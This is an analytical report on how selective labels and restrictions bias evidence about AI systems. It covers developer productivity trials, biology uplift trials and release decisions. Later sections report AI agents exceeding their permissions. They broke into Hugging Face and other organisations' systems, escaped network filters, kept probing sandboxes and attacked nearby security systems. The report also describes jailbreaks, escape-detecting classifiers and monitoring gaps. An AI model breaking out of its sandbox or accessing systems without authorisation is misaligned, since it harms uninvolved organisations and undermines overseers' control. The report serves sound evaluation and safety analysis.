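METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The estimated change in working time with AI was −18% for returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for new ones (−15% to +9%). Six of the original 16 developers did not take part again, and the intervals for the two trials overlap, so the swing from +19% in the first trial to −18% may overstate how much the effect of AI changed.

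In February 2026, METR (2026) called these data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept that condition. The developers most enthusiastic about AI were therefore the most likely to stay out.

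In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who joined the study said they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

This figure is the share of developers who withheld some work, not the share of tasks that are missing. If half of the developers each withheld 40% of their work, 20% of all the work would be missing. If 30% of them each withheld 10%, only 3% would be missing. METR did not report how much work each developer withheld, so an analyst has to try several values.

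### Bounding the effect of withheld tasks

Let w be the share of the work that developers withheld, counted in the hours it would take without AI. If S_in is the change in time on submitted tasks and S_out the change on withheld ones, the change over all the work is

S_all = (1 − w) × S_in + w × S_out

Suppose developers withheld 20% of their work and AI would have halved the time for it. The estimate for new developers then becomes

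0.8 × (−4%) + 0.2 × (−50%) = −13.2%

The table varies both assumptions. The last column uses the saving from the developer's example of 2 hours instead of 20.

| Share of work withheld | AI saves 25% of the time on it | AI saves 50% | AI saves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −6% | −9% | −13% |
| 20% | −8% | −13% | −21% |
| 40% | −12% | −22% | −38% |

An analyst who knew that 20% was missing, but nothing about the withheld tasks except that AI would not slow them down, could still give a range, from −3% if AI made no difference to them to −23% if AI reduced their time to nothing. If AI might also slow them down, the range has no upper limit, because a task can take any number of times longer.

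These figures leave out chance variation. Applying the middle case (20% withheld, half the time saved) to both ends of METR's interval gives −22% to −3%, which is entirely below zero only because of the assumed 50% saving. The formula is also approximate, because METR estimates a typical percentage change per task, which can differ from the change in total hours if AI helps more with long tasks.

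The estimate needs a separate adjustment for the developers who refused to join. If they would have made up a quarter of the group, and AI would have halved their time, the average change in task time goes from −13% for participants to −22% for everyone METR wanted to study. METR did not publish the number of refusals, so the quarter is only an illustration.

The formula can also be used to check whether withheld tasks explain a much larger reported speedup. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which means taking 67% less time. Withheld tasks would have to make up at least 65% of all the work to turn −4% into −67%, even if AI did them instantly, so they are unlikely to explain the difference alone. The survey covered a later period and different people, so both numbers could be right for their own groups.

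### Differences between tasks and between developers

METR thinks its second experiment probably gives a lower bound on the speedup. That inference assumes developers were right that AI would have helped most on the tasks they withheld, but developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect on their own work.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the forum writer TFD reanalyzed METR's published data and estimated a 6% speedup over the whole sample. AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had predicted, before the random assignment, that it would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The developers' predictions therefore seem to be somewhat informative, which gives some support to METR's view of the direction of the bias.

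The difference is small, though. Even where developers expected AI to save an hour or more, it cut the time taken by only about an eighth, so a 50% saving on the withheld tasks looks optimistic. But developers may have withheld the tasks with the largest savings, in which case the remaining tasks are a poor guide to the withheld ones.

Results also varied between developers, and the one who gained most had an estimated speedup of 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data. This gave an overall speedup of about 20%. TFD deliberately chose values that favour a high speedup, did not calculate the uncertainty, and says the method cannot truly correct for selection. The 20% is best read as another scenario, close to the table's figure for 40% of the work withheld and half the time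 saved.

### Unfinished tasks and unclear hours

Some developers submitted tasks but were less likely to finish the ones randomly assigned to be done without AI. One developer finished none of those. This can bias the comparison even if nobody withholds tasks.

Suppose each group has ten tasks. Without AI, eight would take 2 hours and two would take 10 hours, for an average of 3.6 hours. AI halves the time each task takes, so the average with AI is 1.8 hours and the true change is −50%. If the developers without AI abandon their two long tasks, their average falls to 2 hours, and the measured change is only −10%.

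METR adjusts for how long developers expected each task to take, which should remove part of this bias. The adjustment would not help with tasks that turned out much harder than expected. An evaluator should report how many of their assigned tasks developers in each group completed, and record the hours they spent on each task they gave up on, as a lower bound on the time it needed.

Working with agents also makes time harder to measure. If a developer starts an agent and does something else for 40 minutes, they might log an hour for a task that took 20 minutes of their attention, which makes AI look slower than it is. Some developers said the finished code differed in quality between the two conditions, or they chose different kinds of task once they had agents. In these cases, comparing hours does not measure the difference in the value of the work.

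### METR's proposed redesigns

METR listed six ways to continue the research. Most of them reduce one kind of selection and leave or create another problem.

| Design | What it would improve | What it would leave out or make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | Fewer people refuse and fewer tasks stay out | Long projects, and gains that come with practice |
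| Records of ordinary work | Includes people who will not work without AI | No matching work without AI |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and can cover all kinds of work | People misjudge their own speed |
| The same fixed tasks for everyone | Developers cannot withhold tasks | The tasks may be unlike their own work |
| Tests of AI agents alone | Nobody has to give up AI | Does not measure how much AI helps people |
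| Random assignment of whole developers, not tasks | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More people may refuse, and estimates are less precise |

Higher pay is the most direct remedy for refusals. Restoring the first experiment's rate of $150 an hour in the second would have cost about $160,000 more for 800 tasks, assuming tasks again took two hours on average. The higher rate might not have been enough, because METR attributes the refusals mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI.

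Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole study would also make the results less precise. METR would be comparing two groups of fewer than 30 people, and differences between developers would no longer cancel out as they do when each developer works both ways. Developers would have more reason to refuse to take part, because they might have to work without AI throughout.

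Fixed tasks can favour AI. Becker and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which developers built a very simple web server 56% faster with AI. They point out that many similar programs probably appear in the models' training data.

Records of ordinary work include the most enthusiastic AI users, but the measured effect on productivity depends heavily on what the researcher counts. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on a study of more than 100,000 developers by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School. Agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741%, but software releases by only 20%.

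Estimates of time saved based on such records can be too high, because people do work with AI that they would otherwise have skipped or done differently. If an engineer spends an hour with AI on a chart that would have taken ten hours by hand, but would never have made it by hand, AI has not saved nine hours. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff and estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. For this reason, METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound, and Epoch AI treats its own estimates as upper bounds.

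The second experiment and the transcripts therefore probably err in opposite directions. But they cover different people and work, so the true speedup for either group may not lie between the two results.

METR has also measured progress across a whole company, where no developer can withhold a task. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's study inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

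The company-level study covers one company and has no group that worked without AI, so the 80% figure depends on METR's judgement of what else changed. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers study misuse of biology with similar experiments, often called uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with AI than with the internet alone. Until 2026, nearly all public trials tested work on paper or on a screen. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a trial in a real laboratory that randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google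 and OpenAI. Participants had eight weeks to complete five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence related to making a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its rate would have been higher, at 7.8%. The ratio of the observed rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

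The researchers had planned for far higher success rates than they observed, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the observed rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% probability that the effect is positive. They ran this analysis only after seeing the low success rates, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. It is still the more informative result, because it suggests that a gain of more than 2.6-fold is unlikely for these people, tasks and models.

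### Participants who left early

Twenty-five participants left early or missed too many sessions, 13 with AI and 12 without. The main analysis counts their unfinished tasks as failures, though some participants might have succeeded had they stayed.

Counting only regular attendees changes the result for the core task with the highest success rate. Among all participants, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference of 13.5 points that narrowly misses statistical significance. Among regular attendees, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But people chose whether to keep attending, and if AI affected that choice, the AI and non-AI groups of regular attendees are no longer comparable.

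The published rates imply that 11 of the absentees with AI and 10 of those without it had not completed this task. If all 10 without AI would have succeeded and all 11 with AI would have failed, the success rates would be 68.4% without AI and 68.8% with it. If the reverse were true, the rates would be 55.3% and 83.1%. The absentees therefore could not have reversed the AI group's lead on this task, although chance could still account for some or all of it.

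The same calculation is far less informative for the core sequence. If every absentee in one group had completed it and no absentee in the other group had, the first group's completion rate could have been as high as 22%. This is true for either group, so the absentees alone could have determined which group did better.

### Failures that hid the participants' skill

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used the participants' notebooks and AI conversations to test whether hands-on skill is a strong barrier for novices, as some people read the trial as showing. They looked at one task that begins with planning on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group got the planning right, but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task.

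The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Bad plans therefore caused much of the failure, and wrong advice from the models contributed to those plans. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

As with the jailed defendants, nobody knows how the 31 people with bad plans would have done with good ones. If they had succeeded as often as the others, about 25 people in the AI group would have completed the task. The number could be anywhere from 12, if none of the 31 had succeeded, to 43, if all of them had. The estimate of 25 is probably somewhat high, because people who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

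### Anthropic's trials with written plans

Anthropic tested an earlier stage of the same threat. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Experts graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. People with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

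The groups were small. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that each group in one such trial had 8 to 10 people, hired through two contractors. A few unusually able participants can noticeably shift the average of a group that size.

A good plan also does not show that its author could carry it out. Anthropic acknowledges that such trials leave out practical skill, access to materials and persistence. In 2024, it ran a laboratory experiment with eight people and saw no benefit from AI. The group without AI did so well on the basic tasks that there was little left for AI to improve, the same problem that makes easy benchmarks uninformative.

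Studies of on-screen work can show much larger effects from AI than studies of laboratory work. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 1.42 from the laboratory trial, because the first measures accuracy on problems and the second measures success at physical tasks. But someone who had seen only the on-screen results would probably have expected a much larger effect in the laboratory trial than it found, as most experts did.

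### What novices, deadlines and older models leave unmeasured

The models working alone often did better on Zhang's tasks than novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Hong and colleagues saw signs of the same problem, since 40% of their AI group never uploaded an image. A person with more practice might gain more, but participants who used AI more were not clearly more successful, so more use alone may not be enough.

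Trials with novices also provide little evidence about trained scientists, who can spot wrong answers and ask better questions but also need less help. This gap has become more important. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that the company already assumes several of its models could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons, so the assessment focuses on whether models can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. MCNAIR urges Anthropic to expand its tests with human participants.

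A study with a deadline can't show what people would have achieved with more time. In the laboratory trial, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and finished the most commonly completed core task about six days sooner. With twelve weeks, some of the AI group might have completed the whole sequence, but so might some of the other group. A longer trial could therefore show a larger difference or none.

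The participants also had to work alone during set hours, while a real group could share the work and continue at night. In other respects the trial was easier than reality, because the researchers provided an equipped laboratory and the materials and divided the project into separate tasks. This help probably raised success in both groups, but its effect on the difference between them is unclear.

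The trial's models become outdated faster than its other parts. Participants got Claude Opus 4.1 only on 18 August 2025, four days before the end, so the results mostly describe earlier models. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. In a newer virology trial by Anthropic, participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Claude Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that newer models help more, but it does not show how much of the gain would carry over to laboratory work.

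METR (2026) proposes repeating trials like the laboratory one about twice a year. One of its researchers helped run that trial, which cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of full-time work. Most of the costs were fixed, though, and adding another model for the same participants to use would be cheap. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, so METR suggests using faster tests for each release and checking those tests against the trials. It limits the proposal to cases where a company can largely reverse a release, for example by tightening safeguards, and where a few months of extra risk would be tolerable.

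## Tracing how test results lead to further restrictions

METR's proposal depends on companies being able to reverse a release. If people bar a system or limit its use after a poor test result, that restriction can be harder to reverse, because it prevents new results that might contradict the old one. A result that understates a danger can also go uncorrected if it leads people to stop looking for that danger.

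### A system barred after five tasks

Suppose a company gives every new AI system five trial tasks and permanently bars any system that fails two or more. A system that succeeds at 90% of such tasks gets through if it fails none or one:

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.919

The company therefore bars this system with a probability of 8.1%. Afterwards the system gets no more tasks, so nothing corrects the error.

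A system that succeeds only 60% of the time has a 33.7% chance of passing the test. Wrongly approving this system is more likely than wrongly rejecting the better one, but the company can discover the mistake once the system is in use. The system would fail about 20 of its next 50 tasks, compared with about 5 for the better system, and the company can then withdraw it.

If the company tests 100 systems of each kind, it wrongly bars about 8 good ones and wrongly admits about 34 weak ones. Its records will eventually show the 34 weak systems it admitted but not the 8 good ones it barred. A manager who reads them may decide that the rule is too lenient and bar any system that fails even one task. The company would then admit only about 8 weak systems but bar 41 good ones. The manager would see far fewer mistakes, although the total had risen from 42 to 49.

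The share of barred systems that are good depends on the share of candidates that are good. If half of all candidates are good, about 11% of barred systems are good, but if nine in ten candidates are good, more than half of barred systems are.

### Persistent rejection in lending

The loop can also arise when software makes the decisions and learns from the results. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) models a lender that repeatedly fits a statistical model to its repayment records, approves applicants whose predicted chance of repaying is above a threshold, and adds their repayment records to the data. Refused applicants add no records because of selective labels.

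If every later version of the model rejects applicants from the same group, the lender never learns whether any of them would have repaid. The paper calls this "censoring", but the term "persistent rejection" avoids confusion with runs cut short by a budget.

A lender can start persistently rejecting a group because the original data contain no good payers from it, or because the lender becomes more cautious. In one of the paper's simulations, a single increase in the threshold excluded a group from every later round. Changes in the data can have the same effect, for example if the lender stops recording who owns a home but keeps using a model that relies on that information.

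Errors in the records are another cause. In the paper's example, 70 of 100 applicants would repay, but 40% of those 70 are wrongly recorded as defaulters. Only 42 appear to have repaid, so a lender that requires a 50% repayment rate rejects the whole group. An AI evaluator can make the same mistake. If a system can do 70 of 100 tasks, but the test's budget cuts short 40% of the runs that would have succeeded, the system scores 42% and misses a 50% pass mark.

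The researchers tested whether retraining solves the problem. They removed all the good payers in one group from the lender's starting data, then let the lender update its model repeatedly. In one setting, the lender never approved anyone from that group, while a lender with complete data approved 58.6%. Each update used only records from approved applicants, so it added no new information about the group.

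The lender would not have seen the problem in its own figures. AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model ranks a random good payer above a random defaulter. In another setting, the AUC was 0.799 on the lender's own records but 0.679 on a fair sample of all applicants.

These simulations created the gap deliberately, so they show that retraining doesn't close it but don't measure how common such gaps are. Continuing to reject the group may also be the right decision if its members really would default, but the lender cannot tell whether they would.

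A lender must make a loan to see whether the borrower repays it, but an AI developer can keep a system off the market and still test it in a closed environment. A restriction on use therefore need not create a feedback loop unless it also stops the tests.

### When a developer cannot rule out a capability

Weak evidence can lead to more restrictions or fewer, depending on who has the burden of proof. Suppose extra safeguards apply once a system can do half of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and it succeeds at 3 of 10. The 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 11% to 60%, which includes the 50% threshold. The safeguards therefore stay off if regulators must prove that the system has reached the threshold, but go on if the developer must prove that it hasn't.

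With 30 successes in 100, the interval would be 22% to 40%, and the safeguards would stay off in both cases. A developer that wants to avoid the safeguards therefore benefits from more testing if it must rule out the capability, but from less testing if others must prove it.

OpenAI has repeatedly applied safeguards as a precaution. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines two capability levels, High and Critical. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer, without firm evidence that the system had reached that level. In February 2026, it applied its High safeguards for cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex, also as a precaution. Such safeguards reduce what a developer can learn from ordinary users, because nobody sees how useful a blocked answer would have been. The developer can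 still measure the capability by testing a version without the safeguards.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. After a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

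OpenAI then paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The pause also stopped some of the tests. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still on hold until it could move them to more secure computers. It did not list the evaluations on hold. But it was moving safety and alignment work first, which limited how much evidence it lost about whether it could safely lift the restriction.

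*Path to Astra* (2026) describes the stronger evidence OpenAI had by 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While attempting it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In an expert-led test, Astra also devised an attack that ran commands on a computer when its browser opened a file. OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

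Further tests replaced the initial "cannot rule out" result with a positive finding, which strengthened the case for the restriction. OpenAI instead used evidence about Astra's safeguards to justify releasing it. In tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This route to release matters because no finite set of tests can completely rule out a capability. If OpenAI had to rule one out before releasing any model, a precautionary restriction might never end.

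OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers the advanced cyber capabilities at first, and it expected the safeguards to block more legitimate work than it wanted. Records of ordinary use therefore cannot show what the public would do with the full capabilities, or how much defenders would gain from them.

### The pauses after models reached the internet

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts, where it found the first three incidents of unauthorised access by Claude models. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that in two of the three cases, the affected organisations had not noticed. The incidents might have stayed hidden without Anthropic's search.

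On 30 July, Anthropic said it had suspended all cyber evaluations that might reach the public internet. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the halt was short for Anthropic's own testers but lasted "several weeks" for outside evaluations of unreleased models. Meanwhile, outside evaluators could not produce new cyber results for models approaching release. They could still analyse existing records, and during the halt AISI published its report on the unsanctioned actions.

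Anthropic announced on 31 August that outside testing had resumed. The company had added a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards must now keep them off the internet by default, check the environment before each test and watch the models throughout.

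These rules make testing safer but change what the results mean. If the classifier stops a run at the model's first attempt to escape, the evaluator learns that the model tried, but not how far it would have gone. The evaluator should record this as a separate outcome, not as an ordinary failure.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it also planned an independent review by METR, which could check the company's account of what went wrong.

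OpenAI's September pause was shorter but broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had argued that the training was safe on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that before ending the pause, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and complete further attempts to break its own defences.

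OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The statement does not mention evaluation separately, but evaluators run a model the same way other internal users do.

OpenAI tested the repairs by having teams of AI agents try to escape their sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them get out and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming. If the pause had also covered these tests, OpenAI could not have met its own conditions for ending it.

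The evidence that the new defences work comes mainly from OpenAI. The company found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors detecting it, though a harder route could still exist. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all those affecting its product safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

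Two individual models came closer to persistent rejection. OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, and it will not resume training the model that reached the chatbot, so nobody will learn whether further training would have corrected either one. The loss is probably small because developers replace models within months and can test each successor, which a lender cannot do after rejecting a borrower.

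### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave selected partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

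The suspension ended public use after three days, so Anthropic could no longer see which other jailbreaks users would find. Its foreign employees also lost access. The remaining staff could still run tests, and they gave the tasks in the Amazon report to other models. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model they tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

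This comparison matters because a suspension prevents little harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, had a commercial interest in the result, and could test only what the report had demonstrated. A broader jailbreak of Fable 5 might have given the public some of the hacking ability that Anthropic had reserved for its partners. Testers had spent thousands of hours searching for such a jailbreak without finding one.

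The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after 19 days. By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and a US government testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

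This restriction did not become a loop either, because the company and the government kept testing. But the dispute did not settle what evidence would justify a future suspension, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

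Anthropic's new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead, so Fable 5's records will contain few of the borderline requests that led to the suspension. Anthropic would have to review a sample of the blocked requests to find out whether the classifier is too strict.

### When a reassuring result ends the search

If a test understates a capability or a harmful tendency, developers may apply too few safeguards and stop looking for the problem. Suppose a system behaves harmfully in 1 of every 500 runs, and its developer, who considers it harmless, reviews only 50 of its 10,000 runs. About 20 of the 10,000 contain the harmful behaviour, but there is a 90% chance that the review includes none of them. The developer may then take the clean review as a reason to keep reviewing so few runs.

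Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI similarly concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on large training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every run in which models used tools. The attack came from an evaluation, and OpenAI learned of it only a week later, according to Fortune (2026). The company now requires monitoring for all evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models.

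Results from older models can also make a sandbox seem more secure than it is. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached a sandbox's limits, while one newer model often kept looking for a way out.

Outside testers can interrupt this loop. In AISI's simulations, Astra made more unsanctioned attacks than earlier OpenAI models, which suggested that it needed more supervision. OpenAI's own test, based on the Hugging Face attack, could have led to the opposite conclusion on its own, because GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into nearby security systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

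Unlike a barred system, one that is wrongly admitted keeps producing evidence. But that evidence may be harm to other people, and it helps only if someone detects the harm and traces it to the system.

### When a restriction is worth the evidence it costs

A restriction can be right even if the system is probably safe. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a system is safe and worth $10 million a year to its users. There is a 5% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it does $500 million of damage before the company withdraws it. If the company releases it for one year, the average result in millions of dollars is

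0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 500 = −15.5

Barring the system has a value of zero, which is better. But if a safe system would stay useful for ten years, what the company learns from a release is worth more. A closed test could provide some of that information with less risk. The table assumes that such a test costs nothing, catches 80% of dangerous systems and passes all safe ones.

| Decision | Average result over one year | Average result over ten years |
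|---|---|---|
| Bar the system for good | 0 | 0 |
| Release it at once | −$15.5 million | +$70 million |
| Test it, then release it if it passes | +$4.5 million | +$90 million |

Over ten years, a permanent bar is the worst choice, because the company gives up a useful system to avoid a risk it could have tested for. Testing first is the best choice as long as it costs less than $20 million. If the possible damage were $5 billion, an immediate release would lose $155 million on average, but a release after the test would still gain $45 million.

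The 5% and the 80% are the hardest numbers to obtain because they depend on evidence that restrictions remove, so the company should repeat the calculation with a range of values. A one-year release without a test would be justified only if the chance of danger were below 2%, and a ten-year release only if it were below about 17%.

The calculation also offsets one group's losses with another group's benefits. People whose computers are attacked by an AI system may get nothing in return, and they never agreed to take part in an experiment. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* raises a similar objection to approving loans at random to learn more. The lender gains information, but borrowers who cannot repay may ruin their credit records.

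OpenAI's September pause is easy to defend on these terms. The company had just discovered that a central assumption of its safety argument was false, and pausing meant losing 11 days of results. The suspension of Fable 5 is harder to defend, because the known jailbreak gave attackers little that they could not get from other models. The government could still argue that it needed time to find out whether the problem was wider. That would have justified a short suspension with a clear list of what to test, but the government did not even explain its concern in its letter.

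### Signs of a loop

The clearest warning sign that a restriction may outlast its evidence is the lack of a review date. Without a date or published conditions, the restriction continues by default, and nobody has to show that the original result still holds. OpenAI's September pause had no fixed end date, but its published conditions served a similar purpose to a review date. The people affected by a restriction also need to know what the original result was, or they cannot gather evidence against it.

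Another sign is that nobody is allowed to retest the system. In the five-task example, giving barred systems a second set of five tasks would reduce the chance of permanently barring the 90% system from 8.1% to 0.7%, but it would raise the chance of admitting the 60% system from 33.7% to 56%. If admitting a weak system is dangerous, the retest needs more tasks or a stricter pass mark. A right to retest also does little good if the restriction denies testers the access or computing power they need.

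Citing old results for new versions is also a warning sign. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a test of hacking ability. An official who used the older score would underestimate the newer model. Old results can also lead an official to keep restricting a new model because of misbehaviour that its developer has since corrected. Readers can check for both errors by comparing the model version and test date behind each restriction with the version now in use.

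## Collecting the missing evidence and reporting what remains unknown

A review date or a right to retest helps only if someone collects new evidence about the barred cases. The most direct way is exploration, deliberately allowing some otherwise barred cases under supervision to learn their outcomes. *Triage Score* (2026), a paper on risk assessment in the courts, lists several other ways of dealing with selective labels, including staggered rollouts, surveys and near-random assignment of cases to decision-makers. The table compares the main options for someone evaluating an AI system.

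| Method | What it assumes | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | Any barred case could have been picked, and reviewers recognise harm | Expert time, and harm from the cases allowed | An attacker repeats a request until it gets through |
| Appeals that trigger a retest | Those wrongly barred know they can appeal | A retest for each appeal | Analysts treat appealed cases as typical |
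| Simulation | People and systems act as they would in reality | Building and updating the environment | The simulation omits whatever causes the harm |
| Staged widening of access | Harm comes to light before the next stage | Delay | Early users differ from later ones |
| Comparing strict and lenient reviewers | Cases reach reviewers at random | Long records of decisions | No evidence on cases that every reviewer refuses |
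| Relying on expert agreement | Experts who agree are right | Long records of decisions | Experts share the same mistake |

### Sampling 400 of 8,000 refused requests

Suppose an AI system refuses 8,000 requests a month, and its developer wants to know how many were dangerous. The developer picks 5% of them, or 400, at random. A version of the system without safeguards drafts an answer to each one, and an expert reads the request and the draft and decides whether to send the answer.

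If 40 of the 400 prove harmful, the estimated share is 10%, with a standard error of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 0.015

The 95% interval is therefore about 3 percentage points either way. Each sampled request represents 20 refused ones, so an estimated 800 of the month's refused requests were harmful, give or take about 240, and roughly 7,200 were harmless.

The weight of 20 is valid only because the draw was random. If the experts had picked the 400 requests that looked most innocent, the result would be weak evidence about the other 7,600. The experts must also account for every request drawn. If they declined to open 20 of the 400 and found 40 harmful ones among the rest, the harmful share of the sample could be from 10% to 15%.

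The experts' mistakes also affect the estimate. If they catch every harmful request but wrongly mark 2% of harmless ones as harmful, only about 33 of the 40 requests they marked are harmful, and the estimated share falls to about 8%. Estimates for smaller groups are less precise. If 100 of the sampled requests concern hacking and 4 of those are harmful, the interval for hacking is about 2% to 10%.

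An attacker can exploit this scheme if the developer sends the drafted answers automatically. Someone who submits the same forbidden request 60 times has a 95% chance of having it selected at least once. The developer can prevent this by randomly selecting accounts instead of requests, or by not sending the drafts. An expert can usually judge from a draft whether it would help an attacker. The developer needs to send it only to learn what the person would do with it.

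### When one bad outcome would be too costly

Even successful exploration has a downside, which Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, weighs against the value of better decisions later. In his model, accepting a case yields a reward of 1 − c if it succeeds and −c if it fails, while refusing it yields 0. Accepting therefore breaks even on average when the success rate equals c.

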